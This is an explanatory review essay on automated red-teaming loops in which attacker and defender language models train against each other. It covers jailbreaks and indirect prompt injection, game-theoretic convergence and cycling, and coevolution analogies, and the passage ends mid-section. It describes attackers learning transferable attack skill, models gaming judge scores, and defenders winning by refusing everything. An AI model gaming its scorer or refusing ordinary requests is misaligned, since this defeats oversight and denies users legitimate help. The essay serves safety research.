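# Can automated red-teaming loops escalate AI capabilities? Evidence from coevolution, self-play and language-model training

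## How attacker–defender training works and what could escalate

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. The term comes from US military simulations of the 1960s that were used to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). AI developers red-team large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by writing inputs meant to make a model misbehave and giving the successful ones to the people training the next version. Doing this by hand is slow. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that red-teaming Meta's Llama 2-Chat took more than 350 people several months. Developers have therefore given part of the work to models, and some now train an attacking model and a defending model against each other, at once or in alternating rounds.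 In this attacker–defender loop, each model trains against an opponent that is also improving.

Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that gets round the restrictions on a model's output. For example, a user might word a request for malware so that a model trained to refuse such requests doesn't refuse. A prompt injection overrides instructions that somebody else gave the model. In a direct injection, the user's text overrides rules set by the company that built the application. In an indirect injection, the hostile text is in a web page, e-mail or file that the model reads while working for a user, who is often the person harmed. NIST attributes the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so nothing firmly separates an e-mail to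 summarise from an order to carry out. The problem grows as developers turn models into agents, which are programs that browse, run code and send messages with little supervision.

### One round of the loop

Most of the recent loops use reinforcement learning. A developer first trains a language model to predict internet text, then usually fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make highly rewarded answers more likely. This suits red-teaming because nobody has to supply a correct answer, and the most useful attacks are those no human has thought of. The risk is that training reinforces whatever earns reward, including tricks that fool the scorer.

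One example is an injection attack on an assistant that handles e-mail. The training program draws a scenario from a large stock: a user's request, a mailbox, a place where outside text can enter, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the assistant to forward private data. The attacker, a language model, writes text for that place; in some loops it may first try drafts on the defender and revise them. The program then checks that the attack follows the rules, because an attacker that could rewrite the user's own request would win without exposing any realistic weakness. Next, the defender (another language model, or the same one under different instructions) works on the user's request, with the hostile text among the material it reads.

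A judge decides whether the attacker or the defender succeeded. The judge can be an ordinary program when success is easy to check, such as whether data left the mailbox. When the question is whether a jailbreak produced a harmful answer, the judge is usually a third model trained to classify text, and NIST notes that such a classifier can serve directly as the reward. Reinforcement learning then updates the attacker, the defender or both, and the loop moves to the next scenario.

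If the judge rewarded a defender only for resisting attacks, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. To prevent this, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mixes in harmless requests that look suspicious and penalises refusals of them, while *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) rewards the defender for finishing the user's task as well as for resisting attacks.

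The judge's errors also matter, because the attacker and defender both train on its scores. Ge and colleagues used the same scoring model in training and testing. Their method made the defender safer, but by less than that model's scores indicated. On a set of human-written prompts, the scores showed unsafe answers falling from 31.4% to 4.8%, a relative drop of about 85%. Human annotators who read answers to the same prompts found a drop from 17.2% to 8.0%, or about 54%.

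### Fixed attackers, alternating rounds and self-play

Designs differ in which side learns and when. With a fixed attacker, a developer collects attacks from one source, human or machine, and trains the defender on them. The defender learns to resist those attacks but may remain vulnerable to others. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) names reliance on a static attacker as one of the two main limits of earlier safety training.

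In alternating rounds, both models stay fixed while the system collects attacks and answers, and then both are updated. MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming) worked this way. Both sides started from the same 65-billion-parameter model, and the attacker trained on about 1,700 human-written prompts. In each round, it wrote variations on prompts that had already succeeded. Ge and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the defender on the safe and helpful answers together with their prompts, without using reinforcement learning.

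Self-play is training by competing against copies, past versions or simultaneously trained opponents. When opponents train simultaneously, both update continuously, so neither practises for long against an outdated opponent. Liu and colleagues argue that the older routine, attacking first and patching afterwards, leaves attackers specialised in obsolete exploits and defenders always behind. Their argument is plausible, though they are themselves proposing the alternative.

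These designs also differ in whether one model plays both roles. *ACEA* (2026), which proposes a common arena for testing attackers against defenders, contrasts Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, where a single model attacks and defends, with MAGIC, which uses two models so that the opposed objectives do not interfere. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) also describes TriPlay-RL, which includes the judge in the reinforcement learning. Whether the attacker and defender share a model determines which weights are trained to attack.

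Researchers had the idea of using one language model to attack another before any of these loops existed. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had a DeepMind model write questions for a DeepMind chatbot while a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions from an attacker with no special training drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. This was an early case of mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few types. Only the attacker learned, but the paper suggested training both models jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces forgeries and another learns to detect them. MART did something similar in 2023, training the two models in alternating rounds. *Diverse and Effective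 Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extended trained attackers to indirect prompt injection. Loops with reinforcement learning on both sides followed in 2025 and 2026, including Self-RedTeam, MAGIC, CHASE and AdvGRPO, and then OpenAI's GPT-Red. GPT-Red used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

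### Three possible outcomes

Developers hope the loop will produce a safer defender that resists attacks it never encountered in training, from people outside the loop, and still does its ordinary work. Training against attacks can help. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection fell during 2025 as training methods improved. That trend covers many methods, however, so it is unclear how much loops contributed.

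A loop could also produce capability escalation, which is growth in ability that the loop itself causes. Or it could reach an exploitable equilibrium, in which training has settled and the defender holds against its training partner, but an outside attacker still succeeds. Perez and colleagues gave two reasons to expect this. First, an outside adversary needs only one attack to work, while the developer has to defend against all of them, and there are too many possible inputs to search. Second, a judge built to detect hate speech will miss misinformation, so a whole class of harm can go unrewarded and therefore unexplored. NIST adds that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, money or luck can find.

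These outcomes can occur together. A loop can produce a stronger attacker and a safer defender in the same run, as GPT-Red's designers intend. The defender can also become much safer and still be vulnerable to an unfamiliar kind of attack.

### What could escalate, and in which model

"Capability" covers at least three things here. Attack skill is the ability to make other models misbehave. Wider offensive skill includes breaking into computer systems or deceiving people. General ability is performance on tasks unrelated to attacking, such as reasoning, coding or following instructions. A loop might raise one without changing the others.

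When the loop works, the attacker gets better at attacking, and its skill can carry over to models it did not train against, including much larger ones. In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender, each with 8 billion parameters, in three alternating rounds, then tested the attackers on models outside the loop. The attack success rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 16% with the initial attacker to 66% with the final one, and the rate against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 6% to 57%.

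Whether a developer deploys that skill depends on the training design. With separate models, the developer can keep the attacker in house. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6, so the model that learned to attack is not the one OpenAI ships. When a single model plays both roles, the defender has the same weights that learned to attack. The same training rewards refusing harmful requests, so users might be unable to elicit the skill, but only a direct test on the finished model could show that. A leaked attacker would also be hazardous because it might lack safety guardrails. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* recommends building attackers without them, since a guarded model may refuse to red-team.

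Broader offensive skill would also appear first in the attacker, because the defender sees hostile text but is not rewarded for breaking into anything. It is most likely to appear in loops where the attacker writes and runs code or plans over many steps, since those activities overlap with hacking. A high success rate against language models is weak evidence that this skill has grown, because persuading a model to ignore an instruction is a different task from finding a flaw in software. Showing that a loop improves hacking would require testing the attacker's ability to attack software before and after the loop.

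General ability would matter most for deployment, since the defender, the model that reaches users, could gain it. Such gains are also the hardest to attribute to the loop, because developers mix in ordinary training material to keep the models from deteriorating, and that material can raise scores by itself. Diao and colleagues also trained a control model on the same general material without the loop. Over three rounds, their defender's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 4.6 to 13.3, but the control reached 13.4, so that gain can't be credited to the loop. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, the defender rose from 7.1 to 7.4 while the control fell to 6.1. The loop may have protected conversational quality there, but a rise of 0.3 points is weak evidence that general ability grew. In MART, the defender's helpfulness on one test set fell by 3 to 4%.

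Attacker–defender training is designed to produce a stronger attacker, so growth in attack skill is not in itself a side effect. Wallace and colleagues rely on this growth, and they expect each more robust GPT model to provide a better training signal for the next attacker. A gain would be unintended if it went beyond the skill that training rewards, such as better hacking or general reasoning, or if it appeared in a model that was not meant to have it, such as attack skill in a public chatbot. Intended gains can still do harm. Perez and colleagues warned in 2022 that outsiders could use the same technique to attack commercial models on a large scale.

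### Why a falling attack success rate settles little

Researchers usually track a loop by its attack success rate, or ASR. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) gives the classical formula, the number of successful attacks divided by the size of the test set. Others count a test case as a successful attack if any of several attempts succeeds, as Wallace and colleagues do when comparing attack search methods. The two counts can differ widely. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

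Even a consistent count has a deeper problem, because the ASR inside a loop depends on two models that are both changing. Four patterns of change need telling apart:

- In an arms race, both sides keep improving by a measure that does not depend on the current opponent.
- Cycling is repeated change in which old strategies return and no lasting progress is made.
- Loss of gradient, also called disengagement, sets in when one side wins or loses so consistently that the results no longer tell it how to improve.
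- In a mediocre stable state, both sides score acceptably against each other for a long time though both are poor by an outside measure.

A falling attack success rate (ASR) has at least four possible explanations. The defender may be pulling ahead in an arms race, or it may have adapted to the attacker's current strategy while losing its resistance to an earlier one. The attacker may have run out of successful attacks to learn from. Both models may also be weak and settling at an ASR that looks respectable.

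MART shows this ambiguity. The share of the loop's own attacks that drew unsafe answers was 29.7% in the first round, then 31.9%, 20.3% and finally 10.2%. Ge and colleagues stopped there because too few failures remained to easily collect training data for another round, and they suspected that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop. The defender had also improved on human-written prompts, so the decline partly reflected a real gain in safety. But the loop was also losing its training signal by the last round, and the ASR curve alone can't distinguish that from success.

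A cross-time test separates some of these cases by pitting one side's version from one moment against the other side's past, present and later versions. Diao and colleagues ran every attacker against every defender, with these results (share of attacks that succeeded):

| | Initial defender | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
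| Attacker after round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker after round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The final defender yields to only 3.1% of the initial attacker's attempts. This improvement is not visible in the contests between models of the same round, where the attacker's success rate was 54.9%, 59.0%, 51.5% and then 74.0%. Across the whole table, later attackers do better against each defender and later defenders resist each attacker better, with one small exception. Over three rounds, this looks like an arms race rather than cycling. However, every opponent in the table comes from the same loop, so even a full cross-time test cannot show how the final defender would fare against a different kind of attacker.

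## What game theory predicts about such a loop

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. An attacker–defender loop resembles one of its simplest models, the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Liu and colleagues built Self-RedTeam on this model and used it to prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe. However, the proof requires much stronger conditions than any training run provides. Other results in game theory suggest that a loop will cycle or stall before it reaches equilibrium.

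### The objective and its equilibrium

The attacker follows a policy π_A, which gives the probability of each prompt it might send. The defender's policy π_D gives the probability of each response to each prompt. A judge scores the exchange with a number r between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more, depending on its quality. Write V(π_A, π_D) for the average score when these two policies meet. The attacker wants V low and the defender wants it high, which gives the min–max objective:

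min over π_A, max over π_D, of V(π_A, π_D)

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own policy while the other's stays the same. For an equilibrium pair π_A\* and π_D\*, this means

V(π_A\*, π_D) ≤ V(π_A\*, π_D\*) ≤ V(π_A, π_D\*)

for every other policy π_D or π_A. In rock–paper–scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

### Why an equilibrium defender would be safe

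Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, as a safe but unhelpful response. The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt, which scores −1.
2. An attacker that sent only this prompt would bring V down to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well against this defender, so V must already be −1.
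3. A defender that refused everything would score at least zero against the same attacker.
4. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

Nobody would deploy the defender that refuses everything. It serves only as a floor, since an equilibrium defender must score at least as well.

The argument also holds approximately if training stops at a point where neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. V is then at least −ε, because the defender could always refuse, and no single prompt can bring the score more than ε below V. The average score on the worst prompt is therefore at least −2ε. If ε is 0.01, and safe responses to that prompt score zero, the defender fails on it at most 2% of the time. But nobody knows ε. Showing that the attacker could gain no more than 0.01 would require finding the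 best possible attack, which is the red-teaming problem itself. If an attacker stops improving, that shows only that this way of training has stopped finding better attacks.

The theorem also guarantees less when the defender responds at random, as language models usually do, because it then limits only the average score on each prompt. Suppose a game has two prompts. The best possible response to the first is a refusal, worth 0. The second has an excellent answer worth 1 and a dangerous one worth −1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender always refuses it. On the second, the defender would give each answer half the time, for an average of 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching, yet the defender would be unsafe half the time on the prompt the attacker never sends.

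*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantee holds only in expectation and replaces it with a stricter one, based on a subgame perfect equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe response available, such a defender always responds safely. This closes the gap, but largely by definition, because the loop was supposed to produce a defender that responds optimally to every prompt. Wen and colleagues call an exact solution generally intractable for language models and approximate it with alternating rounds, in which the defender practises only on prompts that the attacker wrote.

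### Testing the premises

The guarantee covers safety only as the judge scores it. Even if both players converged exactly, the blind spots that Perez and colleagues warned about would remain, because the players would have optimized for the judge's scores, including its mistakes.

Step 2 of the proof also requires an attacker that can switch to any prompt. But Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites prompts from a fixed stock, can write at most 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and is penalized for drifting from the original model. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) use a similar penalty in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* and acknowledge that it restricts their method to natural-language attacks. They leave other attacks to separate filters. A prompt that the attacker almost never writes can stay dangerous without affecting either side's reward.

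The assumption about refusals needs care as well. In practice, the core of Liu and colleagues' reward has two parts. The defender gains an amount h for a harmless response and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f for the opposite. The totals are:

| Defender's response | Prompt judged harmful | Prompt judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
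| Refusal | h + f | h − f |
| Harmless answer | h − f | h + f |
| Harmful answer | −h − f | f − h |

If h is larger than f, every refusal scores above zero, every harmful answer scores below zero, and the proof holds. If f is larger, a harmful answer to a prompt judged harmless scores higher than a refusal, and a score above zero no longer means the response is safe. This case matters because a judge may class a well-disguised attack as harmless.

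Self-RedTeam also rewards both players for following a set format, and the attacker for preserving the intent of the prompt it rewrites. With these extra rewards, the game is no longer zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on which policies count as valid, and argue that Theorem 1 then applies unchanged. That is not quite right, because the limits exclude policies used in steps 2 and 3. The single-prompt attacker in step 2 is invalid because attackers must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the refuse-everything defender in step 3 is invalid because defenders may not refuse harmless queries.

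One could repair the proof by assuming that some valid defender answers all harmless prompts and is safe on all harmful ones, but developers don't know whether such a defender exists. If the network cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, a defender that has to answer the harmless request will also answer the harmful one, and an equilibrium can include that failure.

Other loops are deliberately not zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker for getting a harmful request answered or a harmless one refused. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for attack strategies that the attacker has rarely used. These changes are sensible, but they weaken step 2. An attacker that can earn other rewards may pass over the most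 damaging prompt, so the fact that it doesn't try an attack no longer implies that the attack would fail.

### Why training may circle the equilibrium

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee convergence to one. In the simplest example of this problem, the attacker chooses a number x, the defender chooses a number y, and V = xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, because when either player chooses zero, V is zero whatever the other chooses.

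Now let both players move at the same time, each taking a small step in the direction that currently helps it. The slope of V is y for the attacker and x for the defender. With a step size of 0.1,

new x = x − 0.1y
new y = y + 0.1x

If we square and add these, the cross terms cancel, and the squared distance from equilibrium becomes 1.01(x² + y²), so it grows by 1% at every step. After 100 steps the squared distance is 2.70 times its starting value, and the distance itself about 1.64 times. The players also circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, so they spiral outward even though each step is an improvement against the opponent's current position.

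Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that simultaneous steps diverge in games of this kind at any fixed step size. If the attacker moves first and the defender responds to its new position, the players no longer spiral outward. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, they stay between about 0.98 and 1.03 times their original distance from the equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that players who alternate steps never reach the equilibrium, although the average of all the positions they visit converges to it. That is one argument for training against a pool of past opponents, but a developer normally deploys the last version of a defender, not an average of its history.

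The players in the example above can converge instead of circling if the update includes a pull towards zero equal to a tenth of each player's current value. Each simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.9901, so after 100 steps the players are about 39% closer. Most of these loops include a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which may steady training in a similar way. However, the pull in the example happens to point at the equilibrium, while in a real loop it usually points back towards the model that needed fixing.

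Under one idealisation, a language model has nothing in common with the toy game V = xy. Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium by treating the defender as a table with a separate entry for each prompt. In such a table, learning to resist one attack never changes the response to another, so the defender has nothing to forget. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on new attacks can change its responses to earlier ones.

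A closer case is adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on inputs that an attacker has slightly altered to cause wrong labels. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers that retrain fully after every attack. Suppose a feature averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. The classifier first learns that high values indicate the first class. The attacker lowers that class's average to −0.2 and raises the other's to +0.2, so the retrained classifier learns the reverse. The attacker then shifts each class the opposite way, and the classifier flips back.

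Balcan and colleagues proved that with enough such features this continues indefinitely, even though the game has an equilibrium in which the classifier ignores the weak features and is robust. More training per round would not help, because each side already responds perfectly to the other's last move. Training the classifier against the best attack on its current version does work. A simple formula gives that attack for linear models, but no such formula exists for language models.

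Min–max games are also hard to solve in general. When a model minimises a single loss, the loss falls as the model improves, but a min–max game has no such measure of progress. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) showed that points where neither player can improve by a small move always exist, at least approximately, but are hard to find when the players' choices constrain each other. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) extended the hardness result to games in which each player has separate limits, as in an attacker–defender loop. Finding these points is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general, for which nobody knows a fast method. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is wrong, no general-purpose training method can be guaranteed to find them quickly.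 This is a worst-case result, so it does not predict that any given loop will fail.

### Progress and cycles in the same game

Whether a loop makes lasting progress depends on how much of the game is transitive, meaning that one strength rating per player accounts for the results. The opposite is a cyclic game such as rock–paper–scissors, where every strategy loses to another and none is better on average. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) proves that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents such as neural networks is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

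An attacker–defender game becomes symmetric if every contestant plays both roles. The margin between two models is then the difference between their results as attackers. Suppose model A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.6, and A and C draw. Each model's rating is its average margin against all three, counting itself as a draw, which gives 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. The differences between these ratings give A a margin of 0.2 over B, B a margin of 0.2 over C, and A a margin of 0.4 over C. Subtracting these margins from the actual results leaves a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4.

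Self-play works well in the transitive part of a game, where learning to beat the latest opponent also makes a player stronger against everyone else. In the cyclic part, a player who learns to beat the latest opponent becomes weaker against others and makes no overall progress. *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that gradient-based methods often stagnate there.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) uses the shape of a spinning top to describe how skill and cycles combine in games such as chess, Go and StarCraft II. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the cycles among strategies of similar skill. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at the tip, so moderately good players can cycle for a very long time without improving, while the best strategies have fewer rivals that can beat them without being more skilled. This favours training against a large and varied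 population of opponents at middle levels of skill.

It is unclear whether red-teaming has this shape. Diao and colleagues' cross-time results look mostly transitive, but they cover only three rounds. Red-teaming also lacks the fixed rules and undisputed results of chess, since a new kind of attack can appear at any time and a judge can be wrong. Even a purely transitive game would guarantee progress only at that game. A higher rating means better attacking or defending under the loop's own scoring, and the theory does not predict whether hacking or reasoning skills would also improve.

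Yu and colleagues describe how cycles could take hold in a loop. An attacker settles on a few effective strategies, the defender trains on those and loses its resistance to others, and the attacker then has little reason to look elsewhere. They call the result a shallow equilibrium, which is close to the exploitable equilibrium described in the previous section. To measure forgetting formally, they take attacks that succeeded at one time and check whether the defender is more vulnerable to them later. This can miss a full cycle. If an attack works 90% of the time at first, 10% in the middle and 90% at the end, the change from start to end is zero.

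A fixed point of comparison should make cycles easier to escape. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) scored evolving players partly against a reference opponent that changed only under strict conditions. In three-strategy rock–paper–scissors, the final distance from equilibrium, by their measure, was 0.0005 with the reference opponent and 0.088 without it. With 1,000 strategies, far fewer than a language-model attacker has, the distances were 0.0108 and 0.0114, so most of the benefit had disappeared.

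### How the learning signal disappears

A loop can also stall through loss of gradient, because one side wins too consistently. The mathematics is simplest for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method used in MAGIC, DACE and AdvGRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

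advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts in a group get the same reward, none is better or worse than the average, so their advantage is zero. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026), the AdvGRPO paper, explicitly sets the advantage to zero in this case, so these groups contribute nothing to training.

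Suppose rewards are pass-or-fail and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group gives no signal is therefore p^G + (1 − p)^G, as Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, also derive. For groups of 8 and 64, that works out as follows:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | No signal from a group of 8 | No signal from a group of 64 |
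|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost never |

With groups of 8, most groups give no signal once the success rate falls below about 8.3%. The formula is symmetric, so an attacker that wins 99% of the time learns as little as one that wins 1%. The defender also learns little when its responses to an attack are nearly always safe or nearly always unsafe. Even with an overall attack success rate of 50%, 92% of groups would give no signal if the attacker succeeded 1% of the time on half the tasks and 99% of the time on the other half.

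When a group contains both successes and failures, even one success is informative, so the difficulty is getting the first one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for an even split.

This has been measured in training on problems with checkable answers. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run in which 85% of groups carried no signal at the worst point. In one of Ellison and colleagues' mathematics experiments, 45.8% of groups contained both outcomes. Choosing problems likely to produce mixed results raised that to 60.7%, and accuracy rose from 37.7% to 39.5%. These experiments use the same algorithm but do not involve red-teaming. Self-RedTeam uses a different algorithm that compares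 results across a whole batch, so the group formula does not apply to it directly.

As a simple remedy, *DAPO* (2025) discards the useless groups and samples again. This takes the most attempts when useless groups are most common. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that seeing both outcomes takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, which is 3 at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.01.

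Graded rewards also reduce the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues' judge scores attacks from 0 to 1, so eight failed attacks can still get different scores depending on how close they came to succeeding. The judge also scores the quality of the attacker's prompt, and the attacker trains alone at first so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start. But a flat refusal still scores close to zero, however good the attack. If the defender refuses all eight attempts, most of the remaining differences in reward come from the prompt score, which can teach the attacker to write better-formed attacks that still don't work.

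Graded scores also make training sensitive to noise. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, seven scores of 0 and one of 0.02 produce almost the same update as seven failures and one complete success. If the 0.02 is only noise in the judge's scoring, the attacker still learns from it as strongly as from a real success. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for how often noise reverses the sign of an advantage. For a group of 8 in which noise and real differences have equal variance, a typical attempt gets the wrong sign about 14% of the time, rising to about 30% when the noise has four times the variance of the real differences. Paulus and colleagues avoid numerical scores by having the judge choose the better of two responses. This gives a signal whenever the judge can rank them, although a wrong ranking still produces a wrong update.

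At a success rate of 1%, the attacker's progress may nearly stop, but an outsider who makes 100 independent attempts with the same success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Can safety follow by induction?

*R²AI*, a position paper by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), makes the more ambitious argument that the loop can be a permanent source of safety, which it calls "safe-by-coevolution". If a system starts verifiably within a safety margin, and each upgrade is designed to return it to that margin through adversarial training and continual learning, the paper argues that by induction the system remains safe as its capability grows.

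Mathematical induction needs a true first case and a proof that whenever one case holds, the next does too. Here the second requirement is only a design goal. Sun and colleagues name methods that might achieve it, but adversarial training is subject to the circling and loss of gradient described above, and neither continual learning nor feedback from the system itself is guaranteed to work. Small failure rates also add up. If each upgrade independently has a 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that 100 upgrades all do so is about 37%. To raise that to 95%, each upgrade's chance of failure would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

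A developer might try to secure the induction step with independent checks, accepting an upgrade only if it resists every attack that earlier versions resisted. That would prevent known weaknesses from returning, but it would not cover new attacks, or old ones made more dangerous by new abilities. A verification method strong enough to cover those could certify each version directly, which would make the induction unnecessary. Coevolution would still help produce good candidates, but their safety would depend on the verification. Sun and colleagues include separate models for verification and place formal proof at the highest of their five levels of safety. Their proposal is most convincing as a research programme that depends on verification succeeding.

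Sun and colleagues also accept that systems will meet risks beyond their current safeguards. When that happens, they propose stopping the system, redefining the safety margin and rebuilding from a verified checkpoint. This requires somebody to notice the failure while it can still be undone. Their inspiration is the immune system, which improves through exposure to pathogens, but they note that living systems can tolerate individual failures, whereas a single catastrophic failure of an advanced AI could be irreversible.

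## Experiments and field studies on coevolving species

Game theory leaves open whether a given attacker–defender loop will keep improving, cycle through the same strategies or stall. Biologists have seen all three outcomes in pairs of species that evolve against each other, such as bacteria and the viruses that infect them. These species evolve rather than being trained, but as in a red-teaming loop, whatever helps one side changes what the other side needs to succeed.

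In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis to explain a pattern in the fossil record. Within a group such as the mammals, a species' risk of extinction seemed to stay the same however long it had existed. If adaptation made species steadily better at surviving, that risk should fall. Van Valen's explanation was that each species lives among others that are also adapting, so their gains cancel its own. The hypothesis is named after a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Later researchers disputed how widely the constant extinction rate holds, but Van Valen's explanation became central to the study of coevolution.

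Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, described how an arms race can escalate when each adaptation in one lineage leads to a counter-adaptation in the other. They also listed possible outcomes. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum that keeps the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a local optimum, as flowers and bees seem to have done, or the race may cycle without settling.

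### Which side faces more pressure

Dawkins and Krebs also proposed the life–dinner principle, which gives a reason why one side might pull ahead. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection should improve the rabbit's escape faster than the fox's hunting.

The principle describes a single chase, and McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, showed that it often fails over a lifetime. In their model, selection is stronger on prey than on predators only if

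b < (ap)² × (N_predator / N_prey) × (m_predator / m_prey)

Here a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, p is the share of attacks that kill, N is the size of each population, m is each species' death rate from other causes, and b measures how sharply hunger raises a predator's death rate. Suppose a is 1, p is 0.5, and m is the same for both species. With equal numbers of predators and prey, selection is stronger on the prey if b is below 0.25. With ten prey for every predator, that limit drops to 0.025. Prey usually outnumber predators, so each prey animal seldom meets a predator and loses little on average by being slow. Biologists call this the rare-enemy principle.

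In McLean and colleagues' second model, a large lead slows evolution in both species. Running speeds in each species vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the faster animal wins the chase. When the two species are equally fast on average, half the attacks succeed, and a slight gain in speed raises an animal's chance of winning more than it would at any other point. When predators are faster by 4 units, they win 99.8% of chases, and the same gain has less than 2% of that effect, so slightly faster prey are still almost always caught. GRPO loses its gradient in a similar way when every attempt in a group fails.

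In many of their simulations, however, the gap stopped widening at some intermediate value. Both species kept getting faster while the share of successful attacks stayed constant. A constant attack success rate can therefore mean either that both sides are steadily improving or that neither is.

### The cross-time test

Biologists separate these cases with the cross-time test, which they call a time-shift experiment. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains why they need it: contests between contemporaries may show little change even when both sides are adapting, because each adaptation offsets another. With microbes, many of which survive freezing, the test goes like this:

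1. Let host and parasite evolve together, and freeze samples of both at regular intervals.
2. Thaw the samples and isolate individual hosts and parasites from each date.
3. Expose hosts from every date to parasites from every date, and record how many infections succeed.
4. Sort the results by the gap between the two dates, so that each parasite meets hosts from its past, its own time and its future.

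A parasite from the middle of an experiment might then produce infection rates like these (the figures are invented):

| | Past hosts | Hosts of its own time | Future hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Fluctuating selection | 30% | 60% | 30% |

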